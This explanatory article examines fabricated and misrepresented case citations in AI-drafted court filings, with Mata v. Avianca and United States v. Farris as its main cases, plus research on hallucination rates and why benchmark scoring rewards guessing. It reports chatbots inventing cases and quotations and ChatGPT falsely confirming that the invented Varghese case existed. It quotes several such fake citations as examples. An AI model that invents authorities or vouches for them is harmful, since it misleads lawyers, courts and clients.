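# False legal citations in court filings drafted with AI

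## What a legal citation does, and the case of Mata v. Avianca

A legal citation identifies an authority, such as a case, statute or rule, that someone arguing before a court uses to show what the law is. A false citation misstates that authority. It may name a case that does not exist, quote words that the case does not contain, or cite a real case that has nothing to do with the point. Lawyers filed false citations long before AI could generate them. Since 2023, lawyers, people representing themselves and some judges have copied citations from AI systems into court documents without checking them, and many of the cited cases do not exist.

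A language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of text, writes new text by predicting piece by piece what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a chatbot built on such a model. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, and a well-formed citation to a nonexistent case is a typical example. Models produce such citations because of how developers build and train them.

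*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, describes the New York case of *Mata v. Avianca* as the first high-profile incident of this kind in the US federal courts. *Mata* began with an airline passenger's injured knee. A handful of invented decisions caused so much trouble in the case because of the weight a federal court gives to earlier decisions.

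### Why courts decide by earlier cases

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, large parts of the law are based on court decisions rather than statutes. Contract, civil wrongs and trusts all developed this way, although legislatures have since changed parts of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a precedent as a decision on a disputed point of law that partly makes up the law itself, so a later court cannot treat it merely as a wise opinion. In one of the entry's examples, a court held a manufacturer liable to a person who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail inside, although the two had no contract. Lawyers then had to work out whether the ruling covered drinks, food, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless.

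Whether a decision is binding also depends on the rank of the court that made it. A federal trial judge in the United States must follow the appeals court for the region, or circuit, even if the judge thinks the appeals court got the law wrong. A court with the power to overrule an earlier decision can end its binding force, and any court may distinguish the decision by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. In France, the legislature officially makes the law and judges apply it, and a judgment on civil wrongs must rest on an article of the code. French lawyers still regularly cite earlier cases to the court, but the judgments do not mention them.

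The encyclopedia's account of why courts should follow wrong decisions is more sceptical than most lawyers' would be. Treating like cases alike is a good reason to follow a sound decision, but hardly justifies inflicting the same error on a second person. People's expectation that courts will follow precedent doesn't help much either, since they are entitled to expect it only where courts already do so or have some independent reason to. Predictability is a better reason, because people who can look up past decisions can estimate what a court will do next and plan around it, provided that everyone is looking at the same real decisions.

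### The parts of a citation

A lawyer who cites a case claims that the case exists, that the reader can find it at the stated place, that the court said what the lawyer attributes to it, and that it is still good law. Each claim can be false independently of the others, and each could be false before AI. Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, recalled a lawyer whom a court admonished in 1993 for relying on a decision without mentioning that a higher court had vacated, or cancelled, it. Another had used ellipses so freely that they changed the meaning of a court's holding.

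The citation of Castel's own opinion shows how the parts divide the work:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 466 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

| Part | In this citation | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* | Who sued whom |
| Volume | 678 | Which volume of the series to open |
| Reporter | F. Supp. 3d | The series: the *Federal Supplement*, third series, which prints decisions of federal trial courts |
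| First page | 443 | Where the opinion begins |
| Pincite | 466 | The page that matters here, on which Castel set the penalty |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 2023 | When the court decided |

A judge can tell from the court and year in a citation whether the decision is binding or only persuasive, and whether it is old enough that later cases may have overtaken it. Peking University School of Transnational Law's *Citing Cases* explains that the pincite directs the reader to the specific pages that bear on the point. Without it, a judge would have to read the whole opinion to check one sentence.

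Pincites also go wrong in ordinary ways. In the same ruling that penalized a lawyer over invented quotations, Elrod cited page 151 of *Mata*, an opinion that begins on page 443. The intended page was probably 451. A reader can spot this mistake and still find the passage, which is impossible with a fabricated authority, meaning a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A misrepresented authority, meaning a real case cited for something it does not say, is harder to catch than an invented case because looking up the citation leads to a real case. Elrod wrote that the AI problem now often involves misrepresented cases or false quotations from real ones.

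The seven parts above don't show whether the case is still good law. *The Indigo Book* (Sprigman and Romig, 2023), a free citation manual, has a separate rule for adding a case's later history, which lawyers find in a database. Westlaw, a commercial database, puts a yellow flag on its copy of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023) because a federal court in Wyoming distinguished the decision in February 2025. The decision still stands, and the flag is there so that lawyers read the later case before relying on *Mata*.

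### Why the court relies on the parties

In an adversarial system, each side looks for the law that favors it and presents that law to a judge, who decides between them. The opponent is the main check on what each side presents. Judges and their staff can and do look cases up, but the system works on the assumption that they won't first have to ask whether a case is real. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court repeated another judge's remark that courts must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before" them.

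In American federal courts, this trust rests on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs or files a document certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and described the lawyer's role as that of a gatekeeper. He also listed the harms a fake opinion causes. The opponent spends money exposing it, the court loses time, and the client may be deprived of arguments that real cases would have supported. Real judges have their names attached to rulings they never made, and a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Fake citations also spread easily. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm at the sanctions stage mistakenly listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities and had to correct it.

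### What happened in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, brought the suit in a New York state court. Avianca moved it to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted to practice, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record. Schwartz continued to do all the legal work.

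On January 13, 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue. Schwartz answered that Avianca's bankruptcy had tolled (paused) the limit. He had only ever practiced in state courts, and the firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and family members, and he took it for a "super search engine".

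Schwartz later filed the record of his prompts. He first asked the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it responded with general statements but no cases. Then he asked for case law, for specific holdings, and for more cases. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz never had the full text of any of these decisions and quoted from excerpts in the chat.

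LoDuca signed the resulting brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. He had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation is correctly formatted, but the volume and page lead to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. Another was *Miller v. United Airlines*, supposedly from the Second Circuit. If the case had been real, Castel, as a federal trial judge in New York, would have had to follow it on any point of law it settled. The brief also cited some genuine cases, but Castel found that only one fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other supported its point in part.

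Avianca's lawyers said in a five-page reply on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases. They listed seven by name and citation and put them in quotation marks to distinguish them from real cases. Neither LoDuca nor Schwartz withdrew the brief in response. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

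The court then ran its own search, also without success, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. In the first order, the court threatened to dismiss the suit if he did not comply. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when in fact it was Schwartz who was on vacation.

On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and LoDuca had only looked over. He attached copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written. He stated that he could not locate the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but did not explain how a case with a page number in the *Federal Reporter* could be missing.

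Anyone who read the first page or two of "Varghese" would have had doubts. It opens with a widow's claim over a death, then abruptly becomes the complaint of a man whose airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It places his bankruptcy under one chapter of the bankruptcy code and later under another. The text breaks off without a conclusion. It cites other cases that do not exist and real ones unrelated to the subject. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". "Petersen", another of the six, cites itself as precedent.

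On May 4, Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not sanction him. The *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) reported that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit had found no party called Varghese in that court since 2010, and that the docket number on the supposed opinion belonged to a different case. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until May 25.

Schwartz filed screenshots with the admission, showing that he had asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked this before one of the two filings and that the chatbot had misled him. In June, however, he declared that he had asked only after the order of May 4, when he already suspected the truth. Castel treated the change of story as evidence against him. He did the same with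 Schwartz's earlier statement that ChatGPT had served to "supplement" his research, because Schwartz had done no other research.

After a hearing on June 8, Castel ruled on June 22, 2023, that the two lawyers and the firm must pay $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to send letters enclosing the ruling to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. He did not order an apology because he thought a forced one would not be sincere. The same day, he dismissed Mata's suit as filed too late, holding that nothing can suspend the Convention's time limit.

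### The first mistake and what came after

The blame for a false citation depends on the state of mind of the filer, the person who signs and submits the document. A faultless filer took reasonable care but missed the false citation. A negligent filer did not take reasonable care and did not notice the risk that the citation was false. A reckless filer noticed a serious risk that it was false and used it anyway. A knowing filer knew it was false and still used it or stood by it.

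By his own account, Schwartz was only negligent on March 1, because it had not occurred to him that a program could make up a case. Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research would have been merely unreasonable, and based Schwartz's violation on the April affidavit. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, had understood that the court could not find the cases either, and had searched for the full text of "Varghese" himself and failed. Castel found that he was aware of a high probability that the case did not exist and avoided confirming it, which the law of sanctions may treat as equivalent to knowing. It is unclear from Schwartz's testimony whether he made that failed search before the March brief or only before the April affidavit. If he made it before the brief, he already had a warning when he first cited the case, and his first mistake was worse than negligence.

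LoDuca's conduct fits the division less well. Castel reasoned that an inadequate check may be merely unreasonable, but LoDuca had made no check at all, and he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. Castel held that this was bad faith from the first filing onward. Many people would call it negligence, even gross negligence, to trust a colleague of more than twenty-five years, so a court can find bad faith in conduct that people would ordinarily call negligent. The vacation letter is easier to classify, because LoDuca knew that it was false when he signed it.

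Castel had raised sanctions himself, without a motion from Avianca, so he needed to find bad faith to impose them. Much of the evidence came from the lawyers' conduct in the weeks after March 15. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

In their defense, the lawyers cited a real case, *Braun*, in which a judge had declined to sanction a junior lawyer over a false statement in a complaint. That lawyer had relied on the client's signed verification and the firm's own files. Castel held that the cases were different because nothing in *Braun* suggested that the lawyer had reason to suspect a falsehood, whereas their opponent's brief and two court orders had given Schwartz and LoDuca reason to suspect one.

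## How language models come to write false legal citations

When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in early 2023, the program could not search a law library and could draw only on what it had learned in training. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers train it to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Both stages contribute to invented cases.

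The format of a legal citation is easy for a language model to learn, but the details are hard. The format hardly varies between court opinions: two names, a volume, a series, a page, a court and a year. The details follow few rules. Volume numbers rise over time, so a model can learn roughly which volumes belong to 2019, but it can't work out the page on which a case begins from the names of the parties. A model can learn the details of a landmark decision because thousands of later opinions repeat them, but most decisions appear in only a few texts. For those, a model can produce a citation in the right format much more easily than the correct citation, and the two look alike on the page, as they did with *Varghese*.

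### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a mathematical reason why pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. They begin with an easier task than writing. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible falsehoods, that a program has to sort. Any language model can serve as the sorter: a statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rates in writing and in sorting are linked:

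errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. When a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones, |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and pretraining normally makes it small. A model that often fails to tell true citations from false ones will therefore also write false citations.

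Sorting doesn't work for facts that no pattern connects to the question, such as birthdays. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing shows how common such errors should be. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a large sample is roughly the chance that the next fact from the same source will be one the sample missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies will make statements about birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

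*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a simpler version of this result and mentioned the penalty in *Mata* as an example of the harm. The later paper extends the proof to models that respond to a prompt and can answer "I don't know".

Neither proof deals with court decisions in particular. The comparison with birthdays works well for page numbers, which are close to arbitrary, but less well for what a case decided, because the court, the period and the kind of parties often give some clue. The comparison also suggests that models should rarely miscite the most famous cases, just as they seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

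Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not imply that false citations are inevitable. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise responds "I don't know", makes no such errors. The theorem's lower bound applies to a model before post-training, so it does not by itself explain why models still guess afterward.

### Why training rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers grade them. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a citation correctly can expect 0.1 points from the guess and 0 from "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer lost one point,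 the same guess would have an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and "I don't know" would score higher. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues base their argument on incentives. They did not train otherwise identical models under the two kinds of scoring and compare them. Their argument gives a plausible reason why developers who compete on test scores end up with models that guess, but it does not show how much of the guessing comes from the scoring.

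In tests on legal material, models that failed to recall the right case usually gave a specific answer instead of expressing uncertainty. For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned 1,000 US opinions into research questions and asked 21 models, without search, for the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. On the tasks that required recall, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case or citation in more than 94% of their failures. Models got no credit for naming a different but perfectly suitable case, and they were instructed to list cases directly, so the 6.8 is weak evidence of how often models invent cases. The 94% figure is better evidence, although some of the answers it counts were real cases.

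Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether language models would choose "none of these" when every other answer was wrong. Each question showed a passage in which a court cites a case, with the description of that case's holding blanked out and a list of holdings to choose from. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the correct choice. Six text-writing models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024) of those questions. Demir ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so allowing more reasoning might reduce the number of wrong picks. But choosing "none of these" from a list is also easier than declining to answer an open request for cases.

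A language model's guesses and correct recollections are worded with the same confidence. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT generated its answer the same way it had generated the case, without access to Westlaw either time.

### Five kinds of error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in court filings into five kinds. The examples below come from real filings, and the brief with the wrong pincite predates ChatGPT by years.

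| Error | What is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The case | A plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. |
| Mismatched name | The pairing of name and location | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Wrong pincite | The page | A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* sent the reader to page 67 for a passage in *Benson* that is on page 68. |
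| Misquotation | The words in quotation marks | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court case, for a sentence about courts' power to "police themselves" that is not in it. |
| Misrepresented content | What the case decided | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what a plaintiff must prove about the exact defamatory words. The opinion does not discuss the point. |

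The kinds can overlap. *Varghese*, for example, was an invented case with the volume and page of a real one. The Princeton blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that a database lookup is enough to expose a non-existent case or a mismatched name. For the other three kinds, someone has to read the opinion.

The five errors also differ in how they affect an argument. A wrong pincite wastes a few minutes of the reader's time. A misquotation may be harmless if the real sentence means the same thing, or it may attribute to a court a rule the court never stated. Misrepresented content can change the outcome of a case, because a judge who trusts the citation will apply law that no court has made.

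Human error also produces the milder kinds of false citation. In appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found more than ten errors the lawyers had missed, including a citation to volume 216 for a case in volume 276. A wrong digit is therefore weak evidence that a filer used AI. Much stronger evidence is a case that nobody can find, cited with parties, a court and a holding, because such invented cases were very rare before language models.

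### What retrieval changes

Many newer products supplement the model's memory with retrieval-augmented generation. A search program first fetches documents that seem relevant, and the model then writes its answer with their text in the prompt. The model can copy a citation from a document instead of reconstructing it from memory, so it is less likely to invent a case.

Vendors of legal research tools advertised this heavily. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) quotes a LexisNexis promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Taken literally, the promise is only that each linked citation leads to a real document, so an answer could still misstate what the document says.

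A language model can cite the wrong law because its search fetched the wrong document. A search program looks for text that resembles the question, and a decision from another state, or a dissent, can resemble it closely. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, describe someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. An assistant could answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule on appeal deadlines that does say 30 days. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who read the first answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they still had time to file. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote their sample answers themselves, so the example shows how a genuine citation can mislead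 but not how often it does.

A model can also misread the right document. Opinions describe both sides' arguments before giving the court's decision, and a summary may present the losing argument as the holding. The text of a decision doesn't change when a higher court overrules it, so a search can return outdated law as readily as current law. CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions, has no information on whether a decision is still good law. If the search finds nothing useful, developers who tune a model to right-or-wrong scoring are still rewarding it for guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

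Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called this a substantial improvement on general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Anyone who checked only whether the cases existed would have missed most of these errors.

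*Fact or Fiction?*, a Princeton thesis written after that test, found that Westlaw's AI research tool had improved but continued to hallucinate. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reviews a trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, had roughly as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced more false material.

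Specialist legal tools are not always more accurate than a chatbot that can search the web. In a comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate and the legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, so roughly one answer in five was wrong with either kind of tool. Such answers have reached judges. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on legal claims from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

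### Measured error rates

Early studies of models without retrieval tested models that are now old. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked publicly available models questions about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The true rates may have been higher, because the researchers accepted some answers when the model answered the same question consistently. Liu and colleagues later manually checked 300 answers from that study in which a model had stated a case's main holding from its citation and year. The original labels had passed 115 of the 300 answers, but only 42 were correct, so models can evidently repeat the same false holding.

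The most useful evidence on how often drafted documents contain invented cases is an experiment that Liu and colleagues ran on eight generations of ChatGPT models. They collected filings in which courts had found AI-made citations, worked out what prompts could have produced those filings, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. One prompt describes a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving the plaintiff's court fees, along with relevant cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw.

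The May 2026 version of the paper names the models, which range from a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 from November 2025. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' statistical test indicates that this rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

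The experiment counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names as false. It treated misquotations and misrepresented holdings as correct, so the true share of false citations is at least as high as the measured share and probably higher. The prompts were also tidier than many real ones. They gave the facts in a numbered list under the correct name for the document, whereas people without lawyers often leave out important information or start from a mistaken idea of the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that prompts with these flaws may lead to more hallucinations. This is plausible, because in other research models filled in missing facts without saying so, but the paper did not measure false citations.

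Other features of the experiment may make the rates too high for today's users. Each model was the default in the free version of ChatGPT in its time, and paying users often had a better one. The models also probably answered without searching the web. The paper does not mention search, and the model names are those of versions that developers use through OpenAI's programming interface, where search is off unless the developer turns it on. The same request typed into ChatGPT with search on might have produced fewer invented cases.

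GPT-5.1 is also no longer current, as OpenAI has moved on to its GPT-6 series. Demir's test included GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it measured something else, namely whether a model picks a wrong holding from a list. The Princeton series includes no rate for any GPT-6 model, and extending its trend in either direction would be rash.

The cause of the rise after 2024 is unclear. Obscure cases are harder to recall, but obscurity alone cannot explain the pattern. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmarks, with a median of more than 500 citations by other decisions. The GPT-4o family cited the least-known cases, with a median as low as 105, and also had the lowest error rate. Training for step-by-step reasoning is another possible cause. Lou and Shin cite a study in which such training made models 24% worse on average at holding back an answer when they should, but nobody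 has shown that this is what happened to GPT-5.1.

Newer models also write more citations per document, and this matters as much as the rate. If a model makes errors at rate *p*, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a brief with 20 citations:

| Model | False citations | Expected number in the brief | Chance of at least one |
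|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, early versions | about 25% | 5 | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, best version | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

The table assumes that citation errors are independent, which is a simplification. A model with little training data on one area of law will probably get several citations wrong in one brief and none in the next. The expected number of errors stays the same, but they fall in fewer briefs, so the chance that any one brief contains an error is lower than the table shows.

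Even so, an error rate that seems acceptable for a single answer is too high for a whole document. To keep the chance of a false citation in a 20-citation brief below 5%, a model could get no more than about one citation in 390 wrong. The best model in the experiment was wrong nearly five times as often.

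## How false citations get past the people who file them

A person checks a citation by opening the case, turning to the cited page and comparing the words there with what the draft attributes to the court. Lawyers did this long before AI, and commercial databases have made it quick. False citations usually reach a court because nobody made this comparison, because somebody made it before the final edits, or because the filer left it to a chatbot. Many of these filers had read the draft, and some had spent hours revising it.

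### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, describes one such draft in detail in *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky, where the trial judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking. That finding moved him up two levels on the scale federal judges use to calculate sentences, and Farris appealed it. His lawyer, Steven Howe, had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. The trial court had appointed Howe under the Criminal Justice Act, which provides publicly paid lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one.

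Howe's office had acquired CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, in August 2025. For the appeal, he told a staff member to upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

The judges' first clue was the name of the file Howe submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the others to two Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources are real. The judges looked for the quoted words elsewhere and found nothing similar, which made a mix-up between cases or a typing error unlikely.

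The briefs also misrepresented both decisions. Howe cited *Washington* as a case where the Sixth Circuit had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court canceled the increase, but over a question of counting that had no bearing on Farris. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed anyone, but that defendant had conceded that he had.

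In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to file a copy of every authority he had cited, taken from Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to discuss any discrepancies. Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly verified the draft, and said he was unfamiliar with the program. The judges gave him credit for his candor but held that lawyers should know how a tool can go wrong before they use it, even one from a trusted legal vendor. They cited the test by Magesh and colleagues that had found hallucinations in such products. They also faulted him for leaving "staff" to supervise the AI's work.

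The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who could discipline him. It also locked his briefs and ordered the appointment of a new lawyer to write new ones, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

Checking whether each case existed would not have caught the errors in Howe's filing, because every case did. He needed to read the passages in the real opinions, which were on Westlaw. Six hours is a long time to spend on a draft without doing that, but a lawyer who is adding arguments and improving sentences has little reason to stop at a quotation that already supports the point. A junior lawyer who is unsure of a citation might leave a blank or a note in the margin, whereas a language model usually fills in the whole citation, so the page looks as if someone has already checked it.

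### Drafts that change hands

In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected explanations that lawyers had given after courts or opponents found false citations. The reporters started from a public database of such cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, then pulled the court records. The lawyers blamed illness, computer trouble and family emergencies, but most often they blamed their assistants.

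In a speech on AI and access to justice, Sookman (2026) said a common theme in the reported cases is that busy lawyers do not review what freelancers and juniors send back. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief gave the drafting to a paralegal and did not read the result carefully. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals, who was handling one for free, paid an outside paralegal to help and filed the draft without looking at its authorities. A Hawaii lawyer hired another attorney by the day, someone the lawyer had worked with before and trusted. In Arizona, a lawyer and the staff attorney who supervised a brief writer had both relied on the writer's credentials and past performance.

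Lawyers have always delegated research, but before language models this carried less risk of false citations. A paralegal almost always had to look at some source to write down a case's name, volume and page, so a citation was evidence that somebody had found the case, though not that they had understood it. A drafter using AI can skip that step, so a signer who still treats a citation as evidence of research may miss a false one.

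False citations can also get through when one firm signs off on another's work without reviewing it. In a Louisiana suit over a city's refusal to allow a property development, one lawyer wrote a filing with ChatGPT and Westlaw's AI research tool and shared it with a lawyer at a second firm. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* reports that the second lawyer was traveling without cellphone service and did not have time to review it. The judge found that both firms had signed off on the document, which cited made-up appeals court cases. Firms from elsewhere also often need local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who signs work that others have done. The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, on the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp" in that role. She had just sanctioned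 lawyers on both sides of one case for citing cases that did not exist.

Explanations from lawyers who hope to avoid a penalty deserve some suspicion. One lawyer in 404 Media's collection said she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted tool that she said could generate fictitious authorities. When a judge of the Eastern District of Louisiana asked her under oath why she had named Westlaw as the source, she answered that she had "assumed" it. Another lawyer, who was by then suspended from practice, had emailed her the citations. A New York lawyer who admitted using an AI tool also reported malware on his office computer and said he was shocked to find that the cases in his filing had changed. The admission that nobody read the cases is easier to believe, because it does not help the lawyer who makes it.

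Deadlines come up repeatedly in explanations of false citations. Lawyers in Michigan were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when, by their account, their internet connection failed. They skipped part of their usual verification and missed false text that AI had put into the short descriptions of several cases. Scott Schlegel, a judge who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told the news agency AFP that time pressure was no excuse: "Just do your job and read the cases." He is right about a lawyer's duty, but deadlines can still help explain the errors. Running out of time used to leave a lawyer with an unfinished brief, whereas AI can now produce a complete one with citations that no one has read.

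### Corrections and edits by the model

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced parts of a ruling by Louisiana federal judge Jerry Edwards Jr. in a personal injury suit against the retailer Lowe's. The plaintiff's lawyer had used the chatbot Claude to write a brief and given the draft to a human law clerk, who found that some of the quotations were hallucinated. The lawyer then showed Claude the errors, asked for corrections and filed the new version without reviewing it. Edwards found seven quotations in it that were either absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented.

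A model without the text of an opinion cannot reliably correct a false quotation from it, because the model can only generate another answer, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked it about *Varghese*. After the clerk's discovery, the lawyer should have doubted every other quotation in the brief, but he treated the errors the clerk had found as the only ones to fix.

Checking a brief with several AI models won't reliably catch false citations if none of them has the text of the court opinions. Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* describes a California lawyer who asked ChatGPT to "enhance" his appeal briefs, ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, and never read the enhanced versions. The appeals court found that nearly all the legal quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

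False citations can also enter a filing after the research is finished. An Oklahoma lawyer told a court that he had asked ChatGPT only to make his writing more persuasive and had not expected it to add citations. *Lawyers Blame Lack Of Review For AI Citation Errors* (Mealey's, 2025) describes four New York lawyers who had confirmed that their citations were accurate, but then used AI and did not properly check them again. Two of the cited sources ended up misquoted.

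The lawyers in these cases seem to have thought of the model as a spellchecker. A spellchecker changes single words and normally shows each change, but a language model that rewrites a passage generates every word again, including those inside quotation marks. It can also add a case, because persuasive legal writing usually contains cases. Checks done before the rewrite don't cover these changes. An ordinary word processor can compare the two versions and show every added citation and altered quotation.

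It can be hard to tell afterward which tool introduced false material into a brief. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., told a court that they had edited a brief with the writing aids Grammarly and ProWritingAid and had not noticed that new quotations and a nonexistent case had been added. But the lawyer who wrote the brief had also taken material from LexisNexis's AI assistant without checking it, despite a warning from the vendor, so any of the three programs could have been the source.

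### The lawyers and firms involved

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, is the largest analysis of the lawyers behind such filings. Pfefferkorn took 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, with court orders from June 2023 to early October 2025. In each case, the opponent or the court said that AI had caused, or was suspected of causing, errors in a lawyer's filing. She read the orders to see which side was responsible and looked up the size of each firm.

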